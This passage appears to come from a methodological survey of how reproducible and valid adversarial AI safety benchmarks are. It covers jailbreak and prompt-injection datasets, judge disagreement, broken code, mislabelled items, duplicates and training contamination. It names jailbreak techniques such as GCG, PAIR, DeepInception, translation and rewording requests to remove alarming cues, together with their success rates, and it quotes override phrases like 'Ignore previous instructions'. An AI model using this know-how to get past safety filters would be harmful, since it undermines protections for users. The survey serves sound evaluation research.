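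Beyer and colleagues reran the attack in each configuration instead of replaying a fixed set of prompts. The table therefore shows how these details affect an attacker's ability to find a working prompt. The experiment didn't measure the effect on results from a downloaded dataset, which might well be larger because stored prompts can't adjust to a new template.

The paper is inconsistent about which filter was used for the 85% result. The table lists the strict filter, but the text describes the run as using the filter from the official GCG code. If the text is right, both the template and the filter changed between the 85% and 77% results, and nobody can say how much each contributed to the difference.

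### Getting the code to run

Many benchmarks come with code that loads the prompts, sends them to a model and scores the replies. If that code runs, using it should remove many of the differences described so far.

*Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined 31 language model safety benchmarks on jailbreaks, prompt injection and hallucination, all released between November 2022 and November 2024. Two doctoral researchers, one junior and one senior, separately tried to run the example scripts in every available repository. They followed the installation instructions and gave up on code that still did not run after four hours of setup and debugging. The manual work took over 220 person-hours.

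Only 39% of the benchmarks had code that ran without modification, and 16% had flawless installation guides. About 45% had guides with some problems. Another 13% had guides that worked but did not list software versions, so those guides may stop working as the software changes. The most common faults in the code were mismatched library versions and file paths that existed only on the author's computer.

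The paper also states that 61% of the repositories needed modification, but this overstates the number that the testers repaired. The 61% is everything left over after the 39%, including benchmarks with no public code and benchmarks whose code never ran. The percentages and topic counts imply the following breakdown:

| Outcome | Benchmarks | Share of the 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Ran without modification | 12 | 39% |
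| Ran after repairs | 9 | 29% |
| Never ran | 3 | 10% |
| No public code | 7 | 23% |

These figures are somewhat generous, because Chu and colleagues used the better result whenever the two testers disagreed. The testers also checked only that the examples worked, so a script that ran didn't necessarily reproduce the published score.

Different people may repair the same code differently, which is a further problem for the nine repaired benchmarks. Of the 27 repositories, 21 used OpenAI's Python library. Version 1.0 of that library replaced the commands for sending a prompt to a model. Four repositories used the old commands without stating which version they needed, and two mixed old and new commands, so no single version could run them. One tester rewrote the commands following OpenAI's migration guide. The other kept the old commands and added code to translate them, or altered the library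 itself.

Both approaches produced working code, and researchers using either could report that they had used the benchmark. Chu and colleagues did not measure whether the two repairs led to different scores. They cite users' reports that different versions of the library can return significantly different replies to the same prompt and random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. These reports make a difference in scores plausible, but they are much weaker evidence than a direct comparison.

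A benchmark's popularity is not a good guide to the quality of its code. Chu and colleagues found that benchmarks by prominent researchers were cited more often, but found no significant link between an author's prominence and their measures of code quality. Benchmarks with runnable code were cited more than those with no accessible code. Only one repository offered a container, which packages the required software in fixed versions and would have prevented many of these problems.

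Reproduction can still succeed with enough effort. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) describes a system that turns papers on jailbreaks into working code. Its developers tested the system on 30 attacks, and most success rates were fairly close to the published ones, with a few large differences in both directions. These were new runs of the attacks, though, so they provide little evidence about whether a stored dataset gives the same score twice.

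### Different items, models and judges

Two laboratories with identical files and working code may still test different parts of the dataset. Beyer and colleagues list published evaluations that used 50, 100 or 159 requests from larger sets, and note that authors often explain their selection poorly or not at all. If a model complies with 30% of AdvBench's 520 requests and two laboratories each pick 50 at random, their scores will differ by about 7 percentage points on average. The difference could be larger if one laboratory deliberately chose harder requests.

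Reusing another team's selection avoids this problem. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) used 50 AdvBench requests that an earlier team had selected to remove near-duplicates. Beyer and colleagues suggest that each new dataset include a small official subset for quick tests, while authors keep using the full set for their main claims.

The model can change too. Kozłowski (2026), in *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark*, warns that a provider can point an existing model name to a new version and that the old version may later become unavailable. An evaluator who repeats a test a year later under the same model name may be testing a different system. If the score has changed, the evaluator may be unable to tell whether the model, its filters or their own setup was responsible.

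With an open model, the evaluator can keep the parameters fixed, but the replies usually still vary. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2-7B at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models locally. In their main test, none of their three judges counted any reply as a success. When they collected 100 replies to each request, with the wording unchanged, a keyword rule counted at least one success for every request, and a language-model judge did so for half of them.

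The number of attempts allowed can also reverse a ranking of attacks. Nguyen and colleagues tested two attacks on a model called Vicuna. One rewrites requests, and the other, DeepInception, places them inside a science-fiction story. They first allowed the rewriting attack up to 25 replies and DeepInception only one, and the rewriting attack's success rate was 32 points higher. When they allowed each attack up to five replies, the rewriting attack's success rate was 50 points lower than DeepInception's. The second test also reduced the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

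Changing the judge can have an even larger effect. Nguyen and colleagues scored eight attacks on three models with three different judges. The first is a keyword rule that counts a reply as a success if it contains none of the refusal phrases on a list. The second is a classifier trained on people's preferences between replies, and the third is the language model Qwen3-30B, following the StrongREJECT scoring instructions. The table gives average success rates for three of the attacks.

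| Attack | Keyword rule | Trained classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation was the best of the eight attacks according to the keyword rule and the worst according to Qwen3. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's replies to the translated requests and found that in 31 of them Vicuna had only translated the request back into English. The keyword rule counted those replies as successes because they contained no refusal, even though they contained no harmful answer.

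The keyword rule was clearly wrong about those replies, but the experiment doesn't show which of the other two judges is better. The classifier scored the translation attack much higher than Qwen3 did, and the other two attacks much lower. The judges also did not always score the same reply. When an attack produced several replies, the keyword rule counted a success if any of them passed, while the classifier scored only one reply, which another model had selected.

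Two widely used judges can also give the same replies different scores. Beyer and colleagues compared HarmBench's classifier with StrongREJECT's on 5,269,564 replies, produced by ten attacks on 25 models. StrongREJECT's classifier consistently gave lower success rates, but the gap varied, by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% across models, so switching judges could change which model looks safest. A laboratory that keeps the original replies can at least rescore them with the other judge.

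### When the files don't match the paper

The projects discussed so far mostly had incomplete instructions or made different choices. In July 2026, Kozłowski audited a project whose files contradicted its own description. In that project, Kozłowski had compared how five families of models wrote reports on chest X-rays under two prompts, A and B. It was not an adversarial benchmark, since nobody was trying to make the models fail, but the mistakes were in ordinary steps that adversarial benchmarks also need, such as choosing a prompt, loading an image and counting the replies.

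The plan called for 300 reports, from 30 sets of X-rays, five models and two prompts. For Claude, the code loaded a default prompt, C, into one part of the program and later tried to replace it in another, but the first part kept its old copy. All 60 Claude requests therefore used prompt C, while the files and progress messages continued to label them A or B. Kozłowski inferred this from the saved code, because no record of the requests as sent had survived.

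The program also ignored a setting in four X-ray files, so it showed the models those images with black and white reversed, although the files were intact. Three of the 300 reports were missing or empty, but the log listed two of them as successful. The analysis then removed missing results separately for each model and prompt and matched the remaining ones by their position in the list. As a result, it sometimes compared results for different X-rays or different medical findings.

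Kozłowski corrected the last error by matching each result to its X-ray and finding. This changed the main test statistic, which measures how much the ten combinations of model and prompt differed, from 154.73 to 182.29. But the public download still contained old model names and results after Kozłowski had corrected the manuscript, so the two did not match.

Kozłowski withdrew the project's performance claims, including its ranking of the models and its claim that prompt B reduced hallucinations. This is a single case, audited by the person who made the original mistakes, so it can't show how common such failures are. It does show that repeating a calculation can't fix a flawed experiment. Anyone with the saved data could now recompute the corrected statistics exactly, but the two Claude columns contain results from the same prompt, so they can't show whether A or B worked better.

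## Are the test items valid and correctly labelled?

Two laboratories that run the same faulty items in the same way will agree on a misleading score. An item is valid if failing it shows the weakness that the evaluator wants to measure. The requirements for validity depend on the kind of data.

Altering an image or text must not change its true label. Suppose an attack on a sentiment classifier replaces "funny" in a film review with "strange", a synonym in some contexts. The review is no longer clearly positive, so a classifier that changes its answer may be correct. Changing each pixel of a photograph by at most 8/255 rarely affects what a person sees, but a much larger change can make the object unrecognisable, and a pasted patch can cover it. The original label must also be right. If a picture of a lynx is labelled "cat", a classifier that correctly answers "lynx" will appear to have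 been fooled by the attack.

A harmful request must ask for something harmful that a model could provide. HiddenLayer's *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets* (2025), a security company's review of public data, describes a set of 82 prompts that mostly try to make a model leak an unspecified password. A model with no password can't leak one, so it passes every such item even if its defenses are weak.

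A reply must contain what the attacker asked for to be labelled a successful jailbreak. If a model agrees to forge a doctor's note but then writes a poem about doctors, the attempt should be labelled a failure.

### How often automatic attacks change the meaning

In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built the AdvGLUE benchmark by applying 14 kinds of attack to five tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language tests. They reported that around 90% of the automatically generated texts either changed the original meaning or misled human readers as well.

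Five annotators judged each text that reached human review. Wang and colleagues kept a text only if at least four annotators chose the original label.

Automatic filters removed 60% to 80% of the texts before any annotator saw them, so people rejected only part of the 90% that were discarded. One filter dropped texts in which an attack had changed more than 15% of the words. Another dropped texts that did not fool all three source models, although a text that fools only one model may be valid. Of the texts that reached the annotators, 30% to 40% failed for lack of agreement, and another 20% to 30% failed because the majority chose a different label from the original. At the midpoint of each range, 1,000 texts would shrink to 300 after the automatic filters and to 120 after human review.

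The annotators rejected about 60% of the texts they saw, even after filters had removed the most heavily altered ones. Without the filters, the share might have been higher.

The filtering also changed which attack looked best. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the T3 attack fooled the source models 91.23% of the time before filtering, but only 3.41% after all the filters. TextBugger, which mainly introduces typos, fell from 69.35% to 8.94%. Its texts kept their labels more often because readers can usually understand a word despite a typo.

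Of AdvGLUE's 4,978 test items, 1,760 did not go through this review. They came from human-written collections or from attacks that add irrelevant text, such as a random web address. Wang and colleagues either treated these items as valid because of how they were made or relied on earlier checks.

Even the reviewed labels are uncertain. Individual annotators agreed with the majority label 85% to 92% of the time on average, depending on the task. When two models both score above that level, it is hard to tell whether the higher-scoring one is more robust or just closer to the majority's opinion on ambiguous sentences.

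### Must a harmful prompt sound harmful?

Collections of harmful requests have had similar problems. The 2024 StrongREJECT paper criticized earlier collections for repetitive and unanswerable prompts. If 20 of 100 requests have no possible answer, a model without safeguards can't score above 80% under a judge that requires useful content. An evaluator might mistake the missing 20 points for safety.

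I2P (inappropriate image prompts), which evaluators use to test text-to-image models, is a more difficult case. In *Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) sampled 100 I2P prompts from each of four categories and reported that only 44% explicitly contained sensitive content and that many were ambiguous or badly written. At first sight, more than half of the dataset seems invalid.

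The 44% is the share that an automatic text filter flagged, so it depends on that filter rather than on human judgment. More importantly, prompts did not need explicit wording to be included in I2P. For *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) collected the prompts from Lexica, a site that stores people's prompts for the image generator Stable Diffusion. They searched for 26 keywords and phrases and took up to 250 results for each. Removing duplicates left 4,703 prompts. Lexica's search compared the query with the pictures, so a prompt could enter the dataset because of the image it had produced, whatever its wording.

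Schramowski and colleagues scored the prompts for toxic language with a separate tool, which rated only 1.5% as toxic. Their classifiers still flagged 39% of the images Stable Diffusion produced from those prompts as inappropriate. They presented this contrast as a finding because it means blocking offensive words in prompts would not reliably prevent inappropriate images.

An innocent-sounding prompt is therefore a valid item for testing an image generator but a poor one for testing a text filter, because its wording may contain nothing objectionable. Zhang and colleagues needed explicit prompts because their experiments started from requests that a safety filter ought to block. They hand-picked 100 for each category, and the same text filter flagged 96% of these on average. That choice was reasonable for their purpose, but a score on their subset can't replace a score on I2P.

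The labels on the images are a more serious weakness of I2P. Schramowski and colleagues warn that their classifiers also flag some harmless pictures, and their estimate of this false positive rate is about 9% overall. If the classifiers missed nothing, the true share of inappropriate images, $t$, would satisfy

$$0.39=t+0.09(1-t),$$

which gives about 33% instead of 39%. The result also applies only to the version of Stable Diffusion they tested. Another generator might turn the same prompt into a harmless picture.

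### Did the jailbreak obtain anything useful?

*Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions for a successful jailbreak. The reply must be relevant to the harmful request, factually correct, in a workable order if it gives steps, and complete enough to use. The paper's tool, SEAV, uses a language model to split a reply into steps, check each step against web searches, check the order and give a score from 0 to 1. A reply succeeds if it scores above 0.25, the score for a minimally usable answer.

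One test compared SEAV with five other judging methods on 154 replies from models that appeared to comply but gave deliberately false information. The other methods marked 57% to 96% of these replies as successful jailbreaks. SEAV did better but still marked 42% as successful. Nobody checked separately that every reply was false, so some of the apparent mistakes may be correct verdicts.

Wu and colleagues then applied SEAV to replies that four public datasets had recorded as successful jailbreaks.

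| Dataset | Recorded successes examined | Still successes under SEAV | Reclassified as invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakQR | 77 | 77 | 0.0% |
| GPTFuzz | 68 | 53 | 22.1% |
| WildGuardMix | 49 | 32 | 34.7% |
| JailbreakBench | 51 | 25 | 51.0% |

These samples are small, and the margin of error for JailbreakBench is about ±14 percentage points. The samples also include only replies that gave a sequence of steps, which made up between a quarter and two thirds of the replies first drawn from each dataset. The rate for other replies could be quite different.

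Wu and colleagues call the reclassified items disagreements, not proven errors. SEAV's verdicts depend on the language model behind it. When they replaced Gemini 3 Flash with GLM-5, the share of deliberately false replies that SEAV accepted fell from about 42% to 18.2%. They describe their results as stable across judges, but a change that large suggests the percentages in the table would also change with a different model. SEAV can also be too lenient. In a later check, it passed instructions as vague as "tighten until secure".

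Some of the disagreements may come from different definitions of success. Under the AdvBench rule, any attempt to comply with a harmful instruction counts, even if the answer is wrong. A developer who wants to know whether a model refuses will prefer that rule. Wu and colleagues accept it for requests that a model should never engage with, such as those about weapons of mass destruction. Someone estimating how much help an attacker would get should not count false instructions. If a dataset records only "success", its users can't tell which definition it used.

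JailbreakQR's perfect result may reflect more careful labeling, as Wu and colleagues suggest. Three people judged each reply as failed, partly successful or successful, and the majority decided. Wu and colleagues removed the partial successes for another test, which left only 262 of the 400 replies, so about a third probably did not fit a simple yes or no.

A judge can get the overall success rate nearly right and still mislabel many items. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judging methods with human labels. One test used 330 replies that were not outright refusals, of which people had marked 73 as successful jailbreaks. JailbreakBench's method agreed with people on 85.5% of the replies, but people had marked only 64.7% of the replies it labelled successful as successful.

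Together with its other scores, these figures imply that the method marked about 85 replies as successes, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 real ones. It would report an attack success rate of 26%, where human labelling gave 22%. The two rates are close because the two kinds of mistake partly cancel. But in a dataset built from the prompts behind those 85 replies, more than a third of the prompts would not have worked.

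The best method in the comparison, JADES, wrongly counted only 3.9% of the failed attempts as successes. It divides a request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each. Mu used the same general-purpose language model for every method that needs one, so JailbreakBench's original judge may do better or worse than these figures suggest.

### How far to trust HiddenLayer's ratings

In May 2025, HiddenLayer rated 12 public datasets as tests for prompt-injection detectors. The ratings are the professional opinion of researchers who develop such a detector.

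| Rating | Dataset | Rows | Labels, according to HiddenLayer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended | Qualifire benchmark | 5,000 | 60% benign, 40% jailbreak |
| Recommended | xxz224 attack dataset | 3,750 | None |
| Recommended | yanismiraoui injections | 1,000 | None |
| Recommended | jayavibhav safety set | 60,000 | Benign, injection or harmful request |
| Use with caution | jayavibhav injections | 327,000 | Half benign, half injection |
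| Use with caution | deepset injections | 662 | 63% benign, 37% malicious |
| Not recommended | HackAPrompt | 602,000 | None |
| Not recommended | cgoosen passwords | 82 | 14% benign, 86% malicious |
| Not recommended | cgoosen contest set 2 | 83 | Not stated |
| Not recommended | geekyrakshit collection | 535,000 | Half "0", half "1" |
| Not recommended | imoxto "cleaned" set | 535,000 | None |
| Not recommended | Lakera Mosscap | 280,000 | None |

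HiddenLayer found that prompts labeled "0" in the geekyrakshit collection were not consistently benign. The imoxto set is a repackaged copy of HackAPrompt, so an evaluator who used both would test on much the same data twice.

HiddenLayer does not apply its standards evenly, though. It faults HackAPrompt for having no labels but recommends two other datasets that have none. Recommending the yanismiraoui set is defensible because HiddenLayer describes it as a collection of injection attempts, and a file that contains only attacks doesn't need labels. The xxz224 set is harder to defend because it mixes benign inputs with attacks. HiddenLayer also complains of label noise in the imoxto set, although it lists that set as having no labels.

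To check its opinions, HiddenLayer sent samples from four of the datasets to three language models and counted refusals. The models refused HackAPrompt's prompts much less often than the malicious prompts from two recommended datasets. HiddenLayer took this to confirm that HackAPrompt's attacks are weak.

Checking a dataset by its refusal rate can't distinguish harmless questions from attacks that always succeed, because a model complies with both and the rate is zero in either case. HiddenLayer acknowledges this and says that the check identifies attacks of medium quality.

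Refusals are also the wrong measure for many prompt injections. A model that ignores the recipe page's hidden instruction to add the word "banana" produces an ordinary summary, not a refusal. Many HackAPrompt entries try to make the model print "I have been PWNED", which is harmless, so a model has little reason to refuse. Evaluators can easily check for success by searching the reply for that phrase. HackAPrompt may therefore still help test whether users can override a model's instructions, even if it reveals little about more serious attacks.

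Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused few prompts from the recommended yanismiraoui set, which conflicts with the set's rating. HiddenLayer attributed the low count to a fault in its method of counting refusals. That may be true, but the same fault could also have affected the HackAPrompt figures.

HiddenLayer sells protection against these attacks, and it ends its review by arguing that the weakness of public datasets makes companies like itself necessary. Its ratings may still be right, but this commercial interest is a reason to want evidence that others can check. HiddenLayer doesn't report how many items it inspected or how many wrong labels it found.

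The ratings have since spread without that evidence. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) uses HiddenLayer's three categories in a review of AI security sources and reports no test of its own. It mentions the missing labels in HackAPrompt but not those in the two recommended datasets, and it names the xxz224 set as one of two examples reliable for research. A reader who found the same rating in both publications might think that two teams had reached it independently.

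Researchers still use the datasets that HiddenLayer advised treating with caution. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, tested prompt-injection filters on the deepset collection and kept its labels as released. They describe the malicious prompts as direct injections and jailbreaks, while HiddenLayer says that the prompts mainly try to provoke politically biased speech. The difference could matter because the final test included only 55 malicious prompts. One filter missed one of them (2%), and if that prompt was really benign, the filter was right to let it through.

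### What wrong labels do to a score

If a dataset labels 1,000 prompts as malicious but 100 of them are benign, a perfect detector will flag only the 900 real attacks. An evaluator who trusts the labels will calculate the detector's recall, the share of malicious items that it flags, as 90% and report that it misses one attack in ten, although it misses none.

More generally, let $e$ be the share of "malicious" items that are really benign, $r$ the detector's true recall and $f$ the share of those benign items that it wrongly flags. Then

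$$\text{measured recall}=(1-e)\,r+e\,f.$$

Because of the last term, false alarms raise measured recall. With $e=0.1$, a second detector that catches 98% of real attacks and wrongly flags half of the benign items has a measured recall of $0.9\times0.98+0.1\times0.5$, or 93.2%. It ranks above the perfect detector despite being worse in both respects, and a detector that flagged every prompt would score 100%.

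Attacks labeled as benign cause the opposite problem. If 50 of 1,000 supposedly benign prompts are attacks, a perfect detector will flag them and appear to have a false positive rate of 5%. A developer who adjusted the detector to stop flagging them would make it less safe.

For altered images and texts, the upper bound on robust accuracy explained earlier assumes that every label is correct, so wrong labels make it unreliable. If 50 of 1,000 images have wrong labels and the target model identifies all 50 correctly, the evaluator will count 50 correct answers as errors. A score of 75% should then be 80%, and the model's robust accuracy could be above the supposed limit.

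In tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, invalid items can raise or lower the attack success rate, depending on what is wrong with them. Harmless requests raise it if the judge counts any helpful reply as a failure of the model. Unanswerable requests lower it if the judge requires useful content. An evaluator who knows only that some items are bad therefore can't tell whether the published score is too high or too low.

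### What repeated items do to a score

As with LJ-Bench's reworded questions, repeated items make a result look more precise than it is. Suppose a model fails on half of 500 prompts. If the prompts are independent, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 4 percentage points. But if the file consists of 100 prompts repeated five times, and the model treats every copy alike, the margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{100}}\approx 0.098,$$

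or about 10 points. A second model that scored 42% on 500 independent prompts would probably be safer than the first, but with only 100 distinct prompts the difference could easily be chance.

Most repeats are not exact copies. Someone may have changed a name or replaced one word, and the model may respond differently to each version. If every prompt appears in $m$ versions whose results have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of independent prompts is

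$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With 500 prompts in groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is about 167, and the margin of error is nearly 8 points. Sending the same prompt several times can still be useful when a model's replies vary at random, because it shows how often that prompt works, but it gives no information about prompts that are not in the file.

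If some prompts appear more often than others, the score can shift. For example, a file might contain 100 distinct prompts, of which 10 work on the model. If those 10 appear 20 times each and the other 90 appear once, the file has 290 rows and the attack success rate is 200/290, or 69%. Counting each distinct prompt once gives 10%. This is a realistic risk in files of successful jailbreaks, since people tend to copy and adapt the prompts that work.

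Repeats do even more harm when the evaluator wants a guaranteed upper limit on the share of attacks that a filter misses. Jawad and colleagues calculate such limits with a method that assumes independent samples. If a filter misses none of 150 independent attacks, an evaluator can be 95% confident that its true miss rate is below about 2%. If the 150 attacks are 30 prompts that each appear five times, the limit rises to about 9.5%.

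Jawad and colleagues dropped exact duplicates before testing. Their cleaned version of the deepset collection has 661 prompts, only one fewer than HiddenLayer counted, so the file had almost no exact duplicates. But searching for identical text misses prompts that make the same request in different words, and those would also make the limit too optimistic.

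## Was the tested system trained on the data?

A system that has already learned from the test items gets a misleading score, even if the items are valid and correctly labeled. Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a system's training data.

Contamination usually raises scores, but with attack prompts it could also lower them. A model learns to refuse a jailbreak prompt if a refusal follows it in the training data, but may learn to comply if a harmful answer follows it. The web contains such answers. Chu and colleagues found 1,803 replies to jailbreak prompts stored as plain text in a public JailbreakBench repository, where 940 of them are labeled as successful jailbreaks.

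### Copies and near-copies

In the simplest case, the training data contains exact copies of test items. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of Olmo 3, a language model. They found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test puzzles in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic problems. The Olmo team had run a filter to remove test items, so the copies were presumably left in by accident, and the team has since fixed the problem.

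A training item can also teach the answer to a test item without sharing its wording. Spiesberger and colleagues call a training item a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. They found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of problems from the programming competition site CodeForces.

To measure the effect of training on benchmark items, researchers trained Olmo 3 on copies of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the other half, whether the copies were exact or reworded. When reworded copies were as rare as semantic duplicates in the real training data, about 4 in every 10,000 items, accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points. Scores on related benchmarks mostly did not improve, which suggests that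 the model had learned to answer MuSR's kind of question rather than gained a general skill.

These figures come from reasoning and programming tests, so they may not apply to attacks. But some adversarial datasets are so repetitive that a model could easily learn their pattern. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) grouped AdvBench requests with nearly identical structure and purpose and kept one from each group, which left 207 of the 520. Splitting AdvBench at random into training and test halves will therefore put close copies in both. For a test request from a group of five, the chance that at least one of the other four is in the training half is about $1-0.5^4$, or 94%.

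### Learning to recognize the dataset

A filter that flags malicious prompts can score well by learning what each source dataset looks like. If every email in the training data is harmless and every prompt in a certain format is an attack, the filter can classify both by their formatting alone.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained filters on the internal activity of language models, using about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. Fomin then repeated the training, leaving out one whole dataset each time, and tested each filter on the dataset left out. The table gives accuracy for filters based on Llama-3.1-8B.

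| Dataset | Filter trained on other prompts from the dataset | Filter trained without the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (harmless emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The two columns are based on somewhat different samples, and the first deepset figure comes from only 116 prompts, but these limitations are unlikely to explain the larger gaps. A separate classifier could also identify a prompt's source dataset 96.6% of the time.

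Fomin does not claim that such shortcuts cause the gap. Switching off the 14 that the analysis identified barely changed the overall result, and the gap may exist simply because an unfamiliar dataset contains unfamiliar attacks. Whatever the cause, a filter's score on a dataset it learned from is a poor guide to its performance on other people's prompts.

Training a system on prompts from the datasets used to test it can make product comparisons unfair. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, rank a filter called Gate first on eight public datasets, mostly by comparing it with published results for its competitors. They trained Gate on about four fifths of the pooled prompts and tested it on the rest, rotating the split until they had tested it on every prompt. Gate had therefore trained on other prompts from every dataset in the ranking. Its competitors may not all have had this advantage.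 Goehausen and Sousa also ran a test that left whole datasets out of training, but they did not base the ranking on it.

### Training against known attacks

Developers also train on known attacks deliberately, and this is legitimate. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that WildJailbreak was proposed for safety training as well as testing. Attackers copy prompts from the web, so a model that learns to resist those prompts is safer against attacks that reuse them.

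But the dataset then says much less about how the model would handle new attacks. Let $w$ be the share of real attempts that use known prompts, $k$ the success rate of those prompts and $n$ the success rate of new ones. The overall success rate is

$$wk+(1-w)n.$$

Suppose both rates start at 40%, and training lowers $k$ to 2% without changing $n$. If 30% of real attempts use known prompts, the overall rate falls from 40% to 28.6%. That is a worthwhile improvement, but the rate on a benchmark made of the known prompts would be 2%.

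Beyer and colleagues warn that a model trained and tested on similar adversarial data will look more robust than it is. They cite an experiment in their appendix, but it supports the warning only indirectly because they did not compare models trained with and without such data. In HarmBench, the replies that attacks such as GCG try to force almost always begin with "Sure, here". In the experiment, they gave several models a harmless request for a blog post about a software library and measured the probability each model assigned to a reply with that opening.

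Many models with extra safety training assigned an extremely low probability to the target reply, even though the request was harmless. Beyer and colleagues infer that these models had probably trained on data with similar replies. If so, the models may have learned to avoid the target's opening phrase, and an attack that aims for that phrase could fail even though the model would still give harmful answers that begin differently. The inference is plausible, but a single prompt can't establish it.

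Their other example, a model called R2D2, is more direct. Its developers trained it against GCG, and it also resists other attacks that try to make a model begin its reply with a set opening. It remains vulnerable to PAIR, which relies much less on that opening.

Training filters to make fewer false alarms can also fail to carry over to prompts from other sources. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) gave filters extra training on harmless prompts that resemble attacks. This nearly eliminated false alarms on test prompts of the kind they had curated, but most false alarms on prompts from outside sources remained. One filter that did almost perfectly on ordinary test data still blocked about a third of the outside prompts, which were harmless but touched on security.

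Researchers who train on a public dataset can still produce good evidence if they test on sufficiently different data. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) trained a model on jailbreak versions of 100 HarmBench requests and tested it on 100 other HarmBench requests in the same format. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) also built its training data from HarmBench, but measured jailbreak success on two separate collections, ClearHarm and part of WildGuardTest. Resisting attacks from a separate collection is better evidence that a model can resist unfamiliar attacks, although the collection may use some of the same tricks as the training data.

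### Old prompts and alarming words

A system can also do well on a dataset it has never seen if the prompts use old tricks that developers have learned to block. Le, Goh and Tang (2026), in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, criticize popular community collections, including the deepset set, for relying on outdated, repetitive attacks such as "Ignore previous instructions" and for including harmless prompts that are often too easy, such as short greetings. A filter that only looks for suspicious keywords can therefore score well on these collections.

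For example, suppose 90 of 100 attacks contain the word "ignore" and none of 100 harmless prompts do. A filter that flags only that word is right 95% of the time. In a more realistic set, the word might appear in 20 of 100 attacks and in 30 of 100 harmless prompts, such as "Ignore the blank rows in this table." The same filter is right only 45% of the time.

Le and colleagues argue this without measuring it, but some published figures are consistent with it. Goehausen and Sousa list a 100% detection rate for Meta's Prompt Guard 2 on 777 attacks from an online game in which players try to extract a password. When Le and colleagues ran Prompt Guard on 159 newer attacks of their own, it detected 25 (16%). The two tests covered different kinds of attack and may have used different settings, so keywords are only one possible reason for the gap.

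Golchin and Wetter tested the role of alarming language more directly. Once they had removed overtly alarming wording from the requests, the average attack success rate across ten models rose sharply: for AdvBench it went from 3.86% to 87.54%, and for HarmBench from 10.55% to 79.10%. (ZDNet Korea reported slightly different figures from the paper's February version: 5.38% to 86.79% and 13.79% to 79.83%.)

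This is better evidence of reliance on surface cues than of contamination. A model that memorized AdvBench might refuse the original requests and answer the reworded ones, but so might a model that never saw AdvBench and learned to refuse anything that sounds criminal. Evaluators could try to separate the two explanations by writing new requests in the same alarming style. A model that memorized AdvBench should refuse the new requests less often than the originals, while a model that relies on cues should refuse both about equally often.

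Golchin and Wetter do not report such a comparison. They found a similar rise on StrongREJECT, from 3.54% to 88.06%, although they had not used that dataset to develop their rewriting. But StrongREJECT is also public, so models may have been trained on it.

The rise may also overstate the effect of the cues. Golchin and Wetter use a repeated version of the same rewriting as a jailbreak technique, so some requests may have succeeded because the rewriting itself misled the model. Still, the original requests clearly make these models look better at handling harmful requests than they are in general.

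### Checking for contamination

An evaluator with access to the training data can search it for test items. Common methods look for shared runs of text, such as 13 consecutive words or 50 consecutive characters. These methods find exact copies with little computation but miss most reworded ones. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the semantic duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues had confirmed. All the filters together removed 10.87% for CodeForces and 0.57% for MBPP.

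A search for 13-word matches also can't find prompts shorter than 13 words. Many of HarmBench's plain requests are probably that short, since *Test-Time Safety Alignment* reports a median length of 17 tokens for them.

Searching by meaning finds more duplicates of test items. Spiesberger and colleagues used one model to find training texts similar in content to each test item and another to judge whether they were duplicates. The second model still missed 30.4% of one type of CodeForces duplicate that people had identified, and the search covered only 1% of the data from Olmo's first stage of training.

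A dataset's maker can also put a canary string, a long random code, in every file. Developers can then exclude any page that contains the code. If a model can complete the code from its first few characters, it almost certainly trained on a page that contained it. A code of 32 random hexadecimal characters has $16^{32}$ possible values, or about $3.4\times10^{38}$, so a lucky guess is practically impossible. A model that fails to complete the code may still have trained on it, because models do not memorize everything in their training data. Someone may also have copied the prompts into a merged collection without the canary.

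Without the training data, an evaluator can compare results on the original items and on fresh paraphrases. Suppose a model refuses 96% of the original harmful requests but only 80% of the paraphrases. It may have trained on the originals, or the paraphrases may just be harder to recognize as harmful. To check, the evaluator can test an older model that finished training before anyone published the dataset. If that model refuses 75% of the originals and 70% of the paraphrases, the estimated effect of contamination is

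$$(96-80)-(75-70)=11\text{ percentage points}.$$

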